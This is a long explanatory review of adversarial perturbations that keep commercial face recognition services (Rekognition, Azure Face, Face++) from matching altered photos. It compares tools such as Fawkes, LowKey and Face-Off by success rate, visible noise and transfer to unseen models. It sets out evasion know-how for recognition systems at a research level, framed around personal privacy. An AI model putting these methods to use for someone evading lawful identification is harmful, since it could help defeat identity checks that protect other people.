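# Visible Noise and Slow Computation in Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Face Recognition Services

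## How commercial face recognition works and how an altered photo can mislead it

Face recognition software identifies the person in a photo or checks whether two photos show the same person. Several companies sell it as an online service, such as Amazon Rekognition, Microsoft Azure Face and China's Face++. A customer's software sends face images to the service through an application programming interface (API) and gets back matches or similarity scores. These services are called face recognition APIs.

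Anyone who can edit a photo before a face recognition service receives it can try to prevent a correct match. Blurring the face would work, but it would also ruin the photo. Researchers have instead found ways to compute changes to individual pixels that leave the face recognisable to people but make the software match it to the wrong person or to nobody. This is a form of adversarial attack, which means altering an input so that a machine-learning model fails. Changes strong enough to work on a commercial service are often visible as noise, and computing them can take from seconds to minutes per photo.

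### From photo to embedding

According to the public description from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Rekognition finds the face in a photo, cuts it out and turns it upright, converts the cut-out into a list of numbers, and compares that list with the list for another face. Azure Face also starts by detecting the face, a step that Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?* lists as required, with a minimum detectable face size of 36 by 36 pixels.

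The exact crop inside a commercial service is secret, but published models show the usual practice. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) located five points on each face, used them to bring the face into a standard position, and resized the result to 112 by 112 pixels. A twelve-megapixel photo is therefore reduced to about 12,500 pixels before it reaches such a model. Cropping removes any changes someone made to the background, and resizing resamples any changes they made to the face, which they may not have planned for.

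Resampling can greatly affect an attack's measured success rate. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) scored 1,000 altered photos twice, once with the whole photo squeezed to the model's input size, a shortcut common in published work since 2022, and once after proper detection, alignment and cropping. A standard attack prevented a match for 54.8% of photos with the shortcut, but only 24.3% with the full process. A second attack, from the same team's earlier work, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. They trace the loss to a mismatch between pixel grids, since the aligned crop samples the face more finely than the whole-photo resize does. Most of the loss disappears if the attacker includes the alignment step when computing the change. Success rates from studies that skipped this step therefore need to be adjusted downward, by an amount that depends on the attack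 method.

A neural network then turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as the face's coordinates. ArcFace uses 512 numbers per face, while Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) used 128 in *FaceNet*. They trained their network on photos in threes, two of one person and one of someone else, and adjusted it so that the embeddings of the matching pair would lie closer together than those of the mismatched pair by a set margin. After training on more than 100 million face images, the network placed photos of the same person near each other across changes of pose and lighting, and photos of different people further apart. Both models scale every embedding to length 1, which puts all faces on the surface of a sphere, so FaceNet's squared distances run from 0 (the same point) to 4 (opposite ends). Deng and colleagues needed only 9 to 15 milliseconds per face for this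 process.

### Matches, thresholds and ranked lists

Verification means deciding whether two photos show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. Identification means finding out who somebody is by comparing a new photo, called the probe image, with stored photos of named people, called gallery images. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), which presents a tool for altering one's own photos, defines these standard terms for a general reader. A single Azure Face gallery can hold up to a million people.

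An invented example shows the difference, using two numbers per face instead of 512. The gallery holds one photo each of Ana, at (1, 0), Ben, at (0, 1), and Carla, at (−0.8, 0.6). The table gives the squared distance from each gallery photo to a new photo of Ana as taken, after a mild alteration, and after a strong one. Two faces match when this distance is below 1.1, a threshold Schroff and colleagues use in their own illustration.

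| New photo of Ana | Embedding | Distance to Ana | Distance to Ben | Distance to Carla | Verified as Ana? | Ana's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 | 1.44 | 3.20 | yes | 1 |
| Mildly altered | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 | yes | 2 |
| Strongly altered | (0.28, 0.96) | 1.44 | 0.08 | 1.30 | no | 3 |

The mild alteration makes identification fail, because Ben now ranks above Ana, but verification against Ana's stored photo still succeeds. Only the strong alteration makes both fail.

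Commercial services report similarity rather than distance, so a high score means a match. Rekognition's scores run from 0 to 100, and the customer chooses the threshold. AWS gives 95 as an example for identity checks and 80 for sorting photos and films. Azure's scores run from 0 to 1, with a default threshold of 0.5. Microsoft's *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy* gives an expected false match rate of 1 in 100,000 at that default, falling tenfold with each 0.1 increase in the threshold. A strict threshold makes it easier for an altered photo to avoid a match but harder for it to pass as somebody else, so a report that a photo "fooled Rekognition" means little unless it gives the threshold.

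Some searches use no similarity threshold. Rekognition's search function returns the faces it finds with the most similar first, and a person can review the list. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, which tests face recognition algorithms, calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification".

The usual measure for ranked lists is rank-k accuracy, the share of probe images for which the right person is among the k closest gallery matches. Ana's mildly altered photo is a failure for the system at rank 1 and a success at rank 2. The choice of k can reverse the verdict on a protective tool. When Cherepanova and colleagues tried Fawkes, an earlier program for altering one's own photos, on Rekognition, it cut rank-1 accuracy from 93.7% to 77.5%, which looks like modest protection. Rank-50 accuracy went from 95.4% to 94.9%. A police officer willing to look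 through fifty faces would hardly have noticed. (They were testing a rival to their own tool, though with its makers' code and at its strongest setting.)

### Moving the embedding within a budget

The pixel changes that someone adds to a photo to mislead a model are a perturbation. Hussain, Huster and colleagues (2022), in *ReFace*, write the task of finding one in a form whose close variants recur across the field:

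maximise d(F(x + δ), F(x)) − λ · LPIPS(x + δ, x), while every pixel value changes by less than ε

Here x is the photo, δ is the perturbation and F is the recognition model, so the first term is the distance between the altered and original embeddings. The second term penalizes visible difference, using LPIPS to score how different two images look and λ to set the weight of that score. The perturbation bound, ε, also strictly limits how much each pixel value can change. With ε at 0.03, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), no value can change by more than about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

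Changes this small can work because there are so many of them. A 112-by-112 colour crop contains 37,632 values. An attacker who can inspect the model can calculate whether to raise or lower each value to move the embedding away from its original position. One change has almost no effect, but thousands that push the embedding in the same direction add up. The standard procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes all the values slightly, recalculates the directions and repeats.

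Cherepanova and colleagues include detection, alignment and resizing in the formula, while Hussain and colleagues start from cropped faces. *Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, 2021) also states the problem in reverse, as a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the match. Distance from the original photo only approximates what the person wants. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal directly, as an altered photo that lies nearer to some gallery photo of another person than to any gallery photo of its real subject. Ana's mildly altered photo meets that condition, but a verification check would still accept it.

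### Which photo changes, and what counts as success

LowKey alters gallery images. People run their photos through it before posting them. If a company later copies those photos into its gallery, a search using an unaltered surveillance still of the same person should find no close match. ReFace instead alters the probe, the image submitted for the search, and leaves the gallery unchanged.

Few people control both the gallery images and the probe images of their face. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) report in *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition, that gallery images generally come from the internet or from government databases of passport and driving-licence photos. Probe images come from social media, police body cameras and company surveillance systems. A cloak, a perturbation that people add to their own photos to avoid recognition, does not change a licence photo that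 the state already holds. If that photo is in the gallery, a search for the closest match can still succeed. Galleries also grow without people uploading photos themselves. Wenger and colleagues note that the US border agency adds entry photos of foreign travellers to a larger government database.

To avoid recognition, called "dodging" in the literature, an altered photo's similarity to one's own photos must fall below the threshold. Being taken for a particular other person, called "impersonation", instead requires similarity to that person to rise above it. A good deal of privacy research measures impersonation, which is a doubtful test for someone who wants to stay unfound. *SIDeR* (2026), for instance, reports scores from Face++ and the Chinese service Aliyun for how closely altered photos resemble a target person, and treats a higher score as better protection. In the invented example,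 the mildly altered photo is within the threshold of both Ben and Ana, so it passes for Ben without hiding Ana. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that successful impersonation did not guarantee a successful dodge on hidden models either.

### Who the attacker is

In computer security, the person who alters the image is called the attacker and the operator of the recognition system is called the defender. Wenger and colleagues write that a person avoiding recognition "takes the role of an attacker", but the labels fit poorly here because the systems that worry such people often hold their photos without consent. Clearview AI, which supplies face searches to governments, had copied more than 3 billion images from public web pages by 2020, and PimEyes offers the public a searchable database of faces. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial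 Machine Learning*, object that the word "attacker" obscures that the person resisting could as easily be a pro-democracy protester, or an academic checking a system for bias, as a criminal.

The formula is the same in every case, but the circumstances differ. People protecting their own photos still want to use them. In Wenger and colleagues' example, somebody who puts a headshot on a personal website wants visitors to recognise the face but scrapers to fail, so visible noise is a problem for that person. Wenger and colleagues also assume that the operator is collecting faces in bulk. They expect current tools to fail against an operator who is looking for one particular person.

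### Working without sight of the model

The formula contains F, the recognition model, which commercial providers keep private. Outsiders do not know the network's design or the photos used to train it, and Rekognition returns similarity scores but not the embeddings used to compute them. A system that people can use but not inspect is called a black-box system.

An attacker can get around this by computing the perturbation on a surrogate model that is open to inspection, such as ArcFace or FaceNet. This relies on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation computed on one model to work on another.

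The alternative is to query the service itself repeatedly and adjust the photo based on its responses. Hussain and colleagues cite two such methods, one needing at least 1,000 queries and the other at least 1,700. At the price Chandrasekaran and colleagues list for Azure and Rekognition, a tenth of a cent per query, that comes to a dollar or two per photo, which is tolerable for one portrait but expensive for an album. Services often limit the rate of queries as well, and Microsoft now restricts Azure Face to approved customers and partners. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also raise a more serious privacy objection. The querying sometimes begins with the unaltered photo, so the person gives the service the face they meant to withhold. Face-Off and LowKey both use surrogates instead.

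Any of these methods can be judged on how often the altered photo defeats the service, how visible the change is, and how long it takes to compute. A larger ε tends to raise the success rate but makes the change more visible. Using more surrogate models or more rounds of nudging can also raise the success rate, but takes longer. Cherepanova and colleagues include all three measures among their conditions for a tool that people will use. It has to work on models its makers have never seen, the photos have to look acceptable, and the wait must not outweigh the protection.

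## Why fooling an unseen model takes a larger change

A barely visible perturbation can defeat a model that the attacker can inspect. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) ran a variant of PGD against ArcFace with a perturbation bound of 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and it prevented practically every match. Parlayıcı and colleagues used nearly the same method and the same bound, but scored the photos on models not used to compute the perturbation, and only 3.2% avoided a match. The share rose to 59.6% at a bound of 16 steps and 96.3% at 32. After proper alignment and cropping, the three shares were about 0.5%, 37% and 91%.

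The two teams used different photos, so the comparison is rough. Their match thresholds also differed, but Croft and colleagues used the looser one, which makes a match harder to avoid.

### Why a perturbation weakens on another model

PGD sets the direction of each pixel change to suit the surrogate. A hidden model was trained on different photos and may have a different design, so some of those changes will push its embedding the wrong way.

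Suppose every pixel value had the same influence, and the best direction to change it was the same in both models for 60% of the values. Changes to the other 40% would cancel two-thirds of the useful changes, and the hidden model's embedding would move only a fifth as far as the surrogate's. The attacker would have to change every value five times as much to move it equally far. In real networks, influence varies across the face and the best direction changes with the photo, but a moderate disagreement between models can still require a lot of extra noise.

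Models respond more similarly when they are trained on the same photos. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on two copies of one small network, the first trained on the same photos as the surrogate and the second on a different collection. A strong transfer attack of the time succeeded on 71.9% of photos against the first copy and 34.4% against the second.

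The surrogate's size and quality also matter. *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2018) measured how often an impersonation computed on one network also fooled a 101-layer target network. The success rate was 24.6% with a surrogate of the same depth and 16.8% with a 50-layer surrogate. Success fell to 14.5% when the surrogate's training set was a tenth the size of the target's, and to 7.1% when it was a hundredth. Commercial providers train on tens of millions of photos or more, which few outsiders can match. Tang and colleagues partly compensated by training surrogates to be especially accurate around the two faces involved, which raised impersonation success on commercial systems from 11% to 62%.

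A longer search on the surrogate doesn't reliably improve the odds of fooling an unseen model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, a single large step succeeded on 31.8% of photos against a hidden model, while ten smaller steps succeeded on 16.3%. The usual explanation is that the extra steps overfit the perturbation to quirks of the surrogate. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who built the Face-Off tool, found that another attack transferred better after 800 rounds than after 100.

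### Face-Off's inequality

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also offer an argument for how large the surrogate's response has to be. It uses a person's centroid, the average embedding of their known photos. Let r(surrogate) be the increase in a photo's distance from that centroid on the surrogate when the attacker adds the perturbation, and let r(hidden) be the same increase on the hidden model. If the two models' embeddings of any given photo are never more than ω apart, then

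r(hidden) ≥ r(surrogate) − 4ω

The factor of 4 comes from the triangle inequality. The increase is the distance after the change minus the distance before it, and each distance is between a photo and a centroid. Replacing the surrogate's embeddings with the hidden model's moves each of these four endpoints by at most ω. In the worst case, all four moves reduce the increase, by a total of 4ω.

This invented example uses ordinary distances rather than the squared ones in the earlier table. Ana's photo starts 0.3 from her centroid on the surrogate. One perturbation moves it to 1.1, an increase of 0.8, and a stronger one moves it to 1.5, an increase of 1.2.

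| Increase on the surrogate | ω | 4ω | Increase on the hidden model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.4 | at least 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.0 | no increase guaranteed |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | at least 0.2 |

With ω at 0.25, the stronger perturbation is guaranteed to have some effect on the hidden model, while the weaker one may have none. A perturbation that doesn't meet the condition may still transfer, because the differences between two models will rarely all reduce its effect at once.

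For a match to fail, the distance must not only increase but also pass the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.0. In the first row, Ana's altered photo is 1.1 from her centroid on the surrogate, but it could be as little as 0.9 away on the hidden model, where it would still match. To be certain of passing 1.0 on the hidden model, the attacker would have to reach 1.2 on the surrogate. This overshoot of 0.2, equal to 2ω, is the extra change needed to fool an unseen model.

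In practice, nobody outside the company can measure ω. If embeddings have length 1, no increase can exceed 2, so the inequality guarantees nothing once ω reaches 0.5. A more basic problem is that separately trained models don't share a coordinate system. Chandrasekaran and colleagues illustrate the argument with two models, one that outputs 128 numbers and one that outputs 512, and the distance between their embeddings isn't defined unless someone first converts one kind into the other. They present the argument as an intuition and say that their method does not guarantee transfer.

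### Amplification and the 2018 tests

To apply this intuition, the attacker computes a perturbation δ on the surrogate and amplifies it by a number α above 1, so the altered photo becomes x + αδ. Every change keeps its direction. With α = 3, a change of 6 brightness steps becomes one of 18. The multiplication takes almost no time, but it makes the noise more visible.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues first tried this on models they could inspect, using portraits of ten celebrities. Raising α improved transfer more than requiring a wider margin of success on the surrogate did. The choice between PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that meets a stated goal, made little difference.

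In August 2018 they moved on to commercial services. They measured a perturbation's strength by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The table shows the approximate norm at which matches began to fail with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The last column converts the norm into brightness steps, assuming that it applies to the surrogate's 112-by-96 crop, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

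| Service | Norm at which matches began to fail | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | about 4.5 | 6 of 255 steps |
| Microsoft Azure Face | about 6 | 9 of 255 steps |
| Face++ | about 12 | 17 of 255 steps |

Beyond a certain strength, further amplification lowered the scores only slightly. PGD needed larger norms than Carlini–Wagner.

These figures are old, though a repeat in 2020 found similar trends. The plotted results all come from one pair of people, with Matt Damon in the photos and Leonardo DiCaprio as the target. They also depend on a match threshold of 50 out of 100 for Rekognition. At the thresholds of 80 and 95 that AWS gives as examples, matches would have failed at a smaller norm.

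Rekognition was the easiest service to fool in the single-pair test, but not in a broader test in the same paper. The broader test covered 30 pairings of six celebrities and measured how often the right person was among the three closest matches. With the Carlini–Wagner attack at fivefold amplification, that rate was 45–55% on Rekognition, 46–58% on Face++ and 8–20% on Azure. With PGD, it was 60–70% on Rekognition, 20% or less on Face++ and about 5% on Azure. The two tests used different surrogates and measures of success, so the norms of 4.5, 6 and 12 are poor evidence for ranking the services. They do show that a perturbation large enough to fool one service can be far too weak for another.

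Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that perturbations for certain people, including members of minorities, failed to transfer even at high amplification (α). They suspect bias in the training data of both the surrogates and the services, but call the observation inconclusive.

### Fawkes and better surrogates

An attacker can also keep the visible change fixed and improve the surrogate, as Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) did in *Fawkes*. The cloaks they add to posted photos are meant to make a company that learns faces from those photos fail to recognise the same people in unaltered ones.

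Fawkes starts by choosing a target identity. It draws a random set of people from a public photo collection, calculates each one's centroid, and selects the person least similar to the user. Then it pairs each of the user's photos with a photo of the target and solves

minimise d(F(x + δ), F(target photo)), while DSSIM(x + δ, x) < 0.007

F is again the recognition model, here the surrogate. DSSIM measures how much the local structure of two images differs, with 0 meaning no difference. The target guides the search and keeps it from producing extreme embeddings that the company could easily spot.

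The target doesn't have to be in the company's gallery. A cloak protects the user as long as the gallery contains someone else whose embedding is closer to the user's real face than the user's cloaked photos are. A larger gallery is more likely to contain such a person. In tests by Shan and colleagues, cloaks worked 68% of the time against a model that could recognize only two people, and over 99% of the time against models that could recognize more than six.

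Those cloaks were computed on the same model that the imagined company used. On a different model, the same kind of cloak moved the photos only slightly towards the target. Shan and colleagues responded with adversarial training. They trained the surrogate further on perturbed photos with the correct names attached, until small perturbations barely moved its embeddings. A cloak that still moves the embeddings of such a model has to alter features that other models are likely to use too. After this change, protection was at least 95% for every combination of surrogate, hidden model and dataset they tried.

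They then tested three commercial services with photos of one co-author. They gave each service 50 photos to learn from, then checked whether it recognised the same person in 32 unaltered ones. The table gives the share of those 32 in which the service failed to recognise the co-author.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Cloak from an adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
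| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last two columns are good evidence that the surrogate matters, because the person and the services were the same in both. The 100% figure is much weaker evidence of how well Fawkes would protect the public, since it comes from a single face. Cherepanova and colleagues' later test of Fawkes on Rekognition, described above, found far less protection. The services also work differently. Azure appeared to train a model on the photos it received, which is the situation Fawkes was designed for, while Rekognition compared each new photo with the stored ones.

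Fooling a more robust hidden model again requires extra noise. When Shan and colleagues gave the hypothetical company a model with much more adversarial training than the surrogate, protection fell to 64%. Raising the DSSIM budget above 0.01 restored it to 100%.

Recent work continues to vary the surrogate. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Zhou and colleagues that trains the surrogate from several sets of initial values and saves copies of it during training. The attacker computes the perturbation on all the saved copies, so it depends less on the quirks of any single one.

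Success against one hidden model doesn't reliably predict success against another, and some hidden models are easier to fool than the surrogate. Yahn and colleagues computed one cloak per person using ArcFace as the surrogate, then measured how often the closest gallery match was a different person. The rate was 90.0% on ArcFace, 77.2% on CosFace, which has a similar training method, and 96.9% on a network called IR50. When they used CosFace as the surrogate instead, the rate was 88.8% on ArcFace and 84.1% on CosFace itself.

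### Resizing, compression and coarser patterns

A website may compress a photo, and the recognition service then resizes it before the hidden model receives it. Both operations remove fine detail, which makes up most of an ordinary perturbation.

If an attacker changes four neighbouring pixel values by +8, −8, +8 and −8, and a program then shrinks the image by averaging each pair of neighbours, the changes become 0 and 0 and the attack is erased. Changes of +8, +8, −8 and −8 would instead become +8 and −8 in the smaller image. JPEG compression has a similar effect because it describes each small block of an image as a mixture of smooth (low-frequency) and rapidly varying (high-frequency) patterns, and stores the high-frequency ones least precisely.

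Zhang and colleagues divided 112-pixel face crops into 112 frequency bands, from coarse to fine. JPEG mainly weakened perturbations in the bands above 50. Recognition depended mostly on the lowest 20 bands and noticeably on the next 20. An attacker therefore loses little by leaving out the finest patterns, since JPEG would weaken them and recognition depends little on them.

Filtering the fine patterns out of a finished perturbation also weakened the attack, so Zhang and colleagues instead used adversarially trained surrogates, as Fawkes had. A model trained to withstand small pixel changes relies more on coarse features, so perturbations computed on it are coarser. They combined a heavily trained surrogate, which produces low-frequency patterns, with a lightly trained one that adds middle frequencies. The table shows their results averaged over nine hidden models.

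| Attack | Success at a bound of 8 steps | Success at a bound of 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transfer attack | 18% | 39% |
| Same attack with low-mid frequency surrogates | 43% | 88% |

The coarser patterns succeeded slightly more often at a bound of 8 than the standard attack did at 16. At equal bounds, photos altered by the two methods scored about the same on structural similarity to the originals.

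On Face++, with photos of ten people and a bound of 16, the new surrogates raised the success rate from 34.7% to 70.2%. Fairly heavy JPEG compression barely changed these rates, to 35.9% and 69.6%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also found that JPEG compression made little difference to Azure's scores. On these services, at least, coarser patterns helped mainly because they transferred better, and much less because they survived compression.

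### When the crop is unknown

Even with a perfect copy of the hidden model, an attacker wouldn't know exactly what image the model receives. Croft and colleagues isolated this problem by using ArcFace for both the attack and the recognition system and changing only the steps in between. They altered 3,000 photos of 300 people with three attacks and tried seven programs for finding and cropping the face.

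When the attacker and the target used the same face detector, the attacks nearly always succeeded. With some mismatched pairs, success fell to 22%, but three of the detectors cropped faces in much the same way, and perturbations transferred between them with almost no loss. Even an identical detector caused some trouble, because the perturbation slightly shifted where the detector placed the face. The resizing formula made very little difference.

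Parlayıcı and colleagues argue that this last finding is consistent with their conclusion, described earlier, that resampling accounts for most of the loss between the laboratory shortcut and a realistic system. In their view, the part of the photo the system samples and the scale it uses matter much more than the formula for blending neighbouring pixels.

In one test, the researchers shifted only the sampling positions, by half a pixel of the final crop. The success rate of a standard attack fell by up to 55.5 percentage points. The rate for their own earlier attack, which produces coarser patterns and puts more of the change on the face, fell by at most 3.5 points. This dependence on a particular sampling grid also distorts published measurements of transfer. If the surrogate and the hidden model resize photos in the same way, some of the apparent transfer comes from the shared grid and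 would disappear on a service that crops differently.

Parlayıcı and colleagues then separated the effect of coarse patterns from the effect of where they are placed on the face. All four versions in the table below allow the same average amount of change.

| Placement of the change | Pattern | Success, whole photo resized | Success, aligned crop | Points lost to a half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
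| Spread evenly | fine | 60.1% | 38.4% | 31.2 |
| Spread evenly | coarse | 41.3% | 31.5% | 0.4 |
| Mostly on the face | fine | 92.9% | 86.0% | 16.6 |
| Mostly on the face | coarse | 91.8% | 87.6% | 0.2 |

Coarse patterns almost eliminated the damage from the shift, but making an evenly spread perturbation coarse also lowered its overall success. This fits Zhang and colleagues' experience with filtering, and suggests that their gains came from the surrogates that produced the coarse patterns. Placement on the face had a much larger effect on success, but the strongest changes in those two versions reached 32 steps instead of 16, making the change more visible where people look. Yahn and colleagues note that noise is much easier to see on smooth areas such as cheeks, and their method allows larger changes in detailed areas and around the eyes, nose and mouth.

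The remedy mentioned earlier, including the alignment step when computing the change, needs no extra noise. It raised Parlayıcı and colleagues' success rates by 24 to 58 percentage points on a commercial service and three modern models they had not used as surrogates. Croft and colleagues assumed less knowledge of the system and varied the crop and resizing at random. This raised the success rate of one attack on a mismatched detector from 66% to 90%, with almost no change in a standard measure of image quality. Each round of their search processes nine versions of the photo instead of one, so it takes more computing time.

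## How much protection is lost when the noise is reduced

If fooling an unseen model takes extra noise, then removing noise should reduce protection. To measure the loss, researchers have to alter photos at several strengths and run every version through a real service. Cherepanova and colleagues did this in 2021 with LowKey, their tool for altering photos before people post them.

### What LowKey optimises

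LowKey searches for the altered photo x′ that maximises

average over four surrogates of ½ [ d(F(A(x′)), F(A(x))) + d(F(A(B(x′))), F(A(x))) ] − λ · LPIPS(x′, x)

F is a surrogate, B blurs the photo slightly, and A finds the face, aligns it and resizes it to 112 by 112 pixels. The first distance is how far the alteration moves the embedding, and the second is how far it moves the embedding after blurring. Both are squared and divided by the length of the original embedding.

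The four surrogates are 152-layer networks, covering two designs and two training methods (ArcFace and CosFace). Using several surrogates improves transfer. When Cherepanova and colleagues used only one, rank-50 accuracy on the seven other laboratory models was 10–50% with the least effective surrogate and 2–19% with the most effective. With all four, it was 2–4% on the four models not used as surrogates. However, all the models were trained on the same photo collection, which makes transfer easier.

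The blurred term forces the search towards coarser patterns. Adding it reduced the rank-50 accuracy of a recognition system that blurred incoming photos from 65–79% to 3–10%.

The last term is the LPIPS penalty for visible change. It covers the whole photo, because a penalty on the face alone could leave a visible box around the face. LowKey has no fixed perturbation bound. The penalty is weighted by λ, so extra noise is worthwhile only if it increases the embedding distance by more than λ times the increase in LPIPS. Some photos therefore end up much noisier than others. Cherepanova and colleagues call Tom Hanks's photo one of the best-looking of the large photos they show, and Tina Fey's one of the worst.

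### Results on Rekognition and Azure

The main test used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 100,000 photos of 530 celebrities, plus a million photos of other people as distractors. Cherepanova and colleagues kept a tenth of each celebrity's photos as probe images and put the rest in the gallery. To imitate a small group of users in a large population, they altered all the gallery images of 100 randomly chosen celebrities but none of the probe images. Azure trains on the gallery and requires a name for every face, so its gallery contained only the 530 celebrities.

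| Gallery images of the 100 people | Rekognition rank-1 accuracy | Rekognition rank-50 accuracy | Azure rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered with Fawkes, strongest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

LowKey almost eliminated correct matches, even among the top fifty candidates. Fawkes gave little protection, although its strongest setting also made visible changes. Cherepanova and colleagues describe both tools' changes as noticeable. Fawkes left marks resembling moustaches or lines on the nose, while LowKey altered skin texture and added spots.

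### Why Fawkes did better in its makers' test

Shan and colleagues had reported 100% protection on both services, using photos of one co-author. Cherepanova and colleagues object that the gallery held only 50 images and that the test counted only the top match. But the small gallery doesn't easily explain the gap, because Fawkes should work better in a larger one.

A better explanation for Rekognition is that it compares new photos with stored ones instead of training on them. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design Fawkes for that. They also say Rekognition returns a match only when the similarity score passes a threshold. Cherepanova and colleagues instead checked whether the right person was among the closest matches. A cloak that lowers a score from 95 to 75 defeats a threshold of 80, but the person can still be the closest match.

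Independent researchers Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) also consider matching more realistic than training a classifier on named people for large-scale face recognition, where the operator may not have a complete list of names. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, they tested both tools mainly on systems that compute embeddings with a fixed model and pick the nearest stored photo.

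None of this explains the result on Azure, which did train on the photos. Azure itself seems to have changed. NDTV, an Indian news outlet, quotes Emily Wenger, one of Fawkes' makers, as saying that Azure "suddenly somehow" became robust to their cloaked images. A student project from January 2021, *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, supports this. Janssen and Carton (2021) repeated the one-person test on Azure with 70 cloaked photos of one of the two students, photos of 40 other people, and 31 unaltered test photos. They tried three cloak strengths, each with its own DSSIM limit.

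| Cloak strength | DSSIM limit | Test photos identified | Azure's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cloak | – | 31 of 31 | 96.6% |
| Low | 0.002 | 31 of 31 | 93.1% |
| Middle | 0.005 | 31 of 31 | 88.9% |
| High | 0.008 | 31 of 31 | 79.3% |

This test again used a single person and a small gallery, so those features of the original test can't explain the difference. The high setting also allowed slightly more change than the 0.007 limit in Shan and colleagues' main experiments.

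The table also shows that a count of matches can hide the effect of noise. Stronger cloaks steadily lowered Azure's confidence, but never enough to prevent an identification. At the high setting the highest score was about 0.89, so a customer who required a score of at least 0.9 would have identified none of the 31 photos.

LowKey's results may not have lasted either. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that LowKey failed against a face recognition model they built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. Fawkes failed against MagFace, a recognition method published in March 2021, even after a major update that April. The figures in the next part therefore describe the services as they were in 2021.

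### Turning the noise down

Cherepanova and colleagues raised λ from 0.05 to 0.08 to make the photos look better. Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy rose from 2.4% to 17.2%, and the share of probe images that Azure recognised rose from 0.1% to 5.5%.

Most searches still failed, but the difference matters to someone who is photographed often. Suppose a company runs ten photos of the same person through Rekognition, and each search independently has the average chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is about 78% with the standard version of LowKey and 15% with the milder one.

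Cherepanova and colleagues call this a huge loss for a small reduction in noise. The size of the loss is clear, but they don't show how much the noise fell. Raising λ by 60% increases the formula's penalty for visible change by 60%, which doesn't necessarily reduce that change by 60%. They give no LPIPS scores for either version.

In laboratory tests with a single ArcFace-trained surrogate, reducing the noise barely affected the attack's success on that surrogate but removed much of its transfer to other models. Rank-50 accuracy on the surrogate was 0.3% with the milder perturbation, compared with 0.1% at full strength. On the other seven models, accuracy rose from 10–50% at full strength to 29–71%. (A caption attributes the milder results to a second photo collection, but the accuracies for unaltered photos match FaceScrub's.)

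A second experiment varied the strength in smaller steps, using full-size photos of ten people, each with about 17 gallery images and 20 probe images. LowKey works in rounds, and each round raises or lowers every pixel value by the same small amount, so the most a value can change in 10 rounds is a fifth of the most it can change in 50.

| Rounds | Rekognition rank-1 accuracy | Rekognition rank-50 accuracy | Azure rank-1 accuracy |
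|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered) | 89.0% | 98.5% | 86.0% |
| 10 | 63.0% | 94.5% | 75.5% |
| 20 | 34.0% | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| 30 | 20.5% | 36.5% | 12.7% |
| 40 | 14.5% | 36.0% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 11.0% | 32.5% | 0.0% |

How much protection is lost by reducing the noise depends on the starting number of rounds. Going from 50 rounds to 30 raised Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy by only 4 percentage points, while going from 20 to 10 raised it by 35. On Azure, protection was complete at 50 rounds, but accuracy was 12.7% at 30. Someone worried only about Rekognition could have stopped at 30 rounds and lost little protection, but people rarely know which service will process the photos they post.

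The test described earlier, in which Parlayıcı and colleagues varied the perturbation bound of a standard attack on laboratory models, gives a similar curve. After proper alignment and cropping, the share of photos that avoided a match was 91% at a bound of 32 brightness steps, 83% at 26, 64% at 21, 37% at 16 and 14% at 12. The share fell by less than 10 points when the bound was cut from 32 to 26, but by 27 points when it was cut from 21 to 16. One would expect a curve of this shape if most photos need a moderate amount of noise to cross the match threshold, while a few need very little or a great deal.

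In LowKey's table, unlike in this comparison, the photos with less noise also had a shorter search, of only ten rounds. A longer search held to the same small change might have protected them better, so the table may overstate how much protection is lost by reducing the noise. However, the mixed results on longer searches in the previous section suggest that extra rounds don't always help against an unseen model.

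### Large photos, small galleries and JPEG

At 50 rounds, Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy was 32.5% on full-size photos, compared with 2.4% in the main test. The two tests also differed in the number of people, but Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the gap to photo size. A commercial service detects, aligns and rescales the face in its own way, and these steps change a large photo more than a small one.

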